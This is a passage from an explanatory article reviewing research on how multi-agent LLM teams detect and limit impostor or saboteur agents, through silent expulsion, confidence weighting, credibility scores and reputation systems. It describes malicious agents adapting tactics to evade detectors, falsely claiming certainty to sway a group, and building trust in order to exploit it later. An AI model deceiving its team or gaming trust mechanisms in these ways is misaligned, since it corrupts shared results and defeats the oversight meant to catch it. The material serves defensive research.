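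Secrecy also makes it harder for an impostor to adapt. An impostor in the discussion can read why its colleagues suspect it and change its tactics, whereas one expelled silently learns only that it was caught. Even so, detectors go out of date. One that looked for telltale word pairs was almost perfect on the early tactics and almost useless on the refined ones. The researchers' own detector could adjust to a new tactic from ten examples of impostors and ten of honest agents. This improved its score on 43 of 62 tactics, but someone first has to catch the impostor ten times by other means.

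All of these results come from one model playing chess, with at most one impostor and 20 games per condition. Le Mercier and colleagues say the conclusions can't be applied directly to other tasks. Chess is also unusual because an engine can score every decision. None of the 14 conditions shows how much expulsion harms a team with no impostor.

### Giving suspects less weight

A team can give a suspect's answers less weight instead of removing the suspect. One approach bases the weight on each agent's confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their version gives the right answer even when six of seven agents are faulty. They tested it on ten questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak models didn't. The perfect scores came from a probe that estimated confidence from a model's internal activity,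 after training on answers already marked right or wrong. The probe was in effect a trusted tester, so the result doesn't conflict with the half limit. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the group was right on only 20–40% of the safety questions.

A saboteur can claim any level of confidence. Lee and colleagues put four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol in a group with three saboteurs that always claimed to be certain. The four had solved every problem in a mathematics competition by themselves. After the agents exchanged answers and weighted them by stated confidence, the four got 10% of the problems right. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself, the four got 93% right.

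The other approach uses past performance. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system in which every agent starts with the same credibility score. After each question, an outside model grades the group's answer and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Agents gain credibility for contributing to good answers and lose it for contributing to bad ones. When three of the five agents were adversarial, using the scores raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%.

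Here too, an outside judge makes it possible to tolerate a faulty majority. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge with a weaker model, accuracy on those problems fell by 54%. They also ask why a team with a strong enough judge shouldn't just give the judge the task. On the same type of problem, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scores, partly because the supposed adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer.

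An agent can also build up trust in order to exploit it later. In a simulation in *DART* (2026), three malicious agents won 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds while they were gaining trust. The system eventually quarantined all three, but those that mixed in some honest work lost their reputation more slowly. Separate scores for separate skills don't fully solve the problem. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) finds that if good work at one skill also counts towards another, an agent can earn trust at an easy skill and exploit it at a different one.

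In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to limit this by checking each agent's current answer as well as its record, and by capping the combined influence of agents that share a model. They tested ten agents, three of them malicious. On hard mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 62% of the time under attack and 67% without an attack, compared with 54% and 59% for the best alternative. Its lead was eight points in both cases, so most of the advantage seems to come from picking better answers in general, not from resisting saboteurs. Against agents that first built a reputation and then attacked, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight coding tests, by one to three points, and tied in two.
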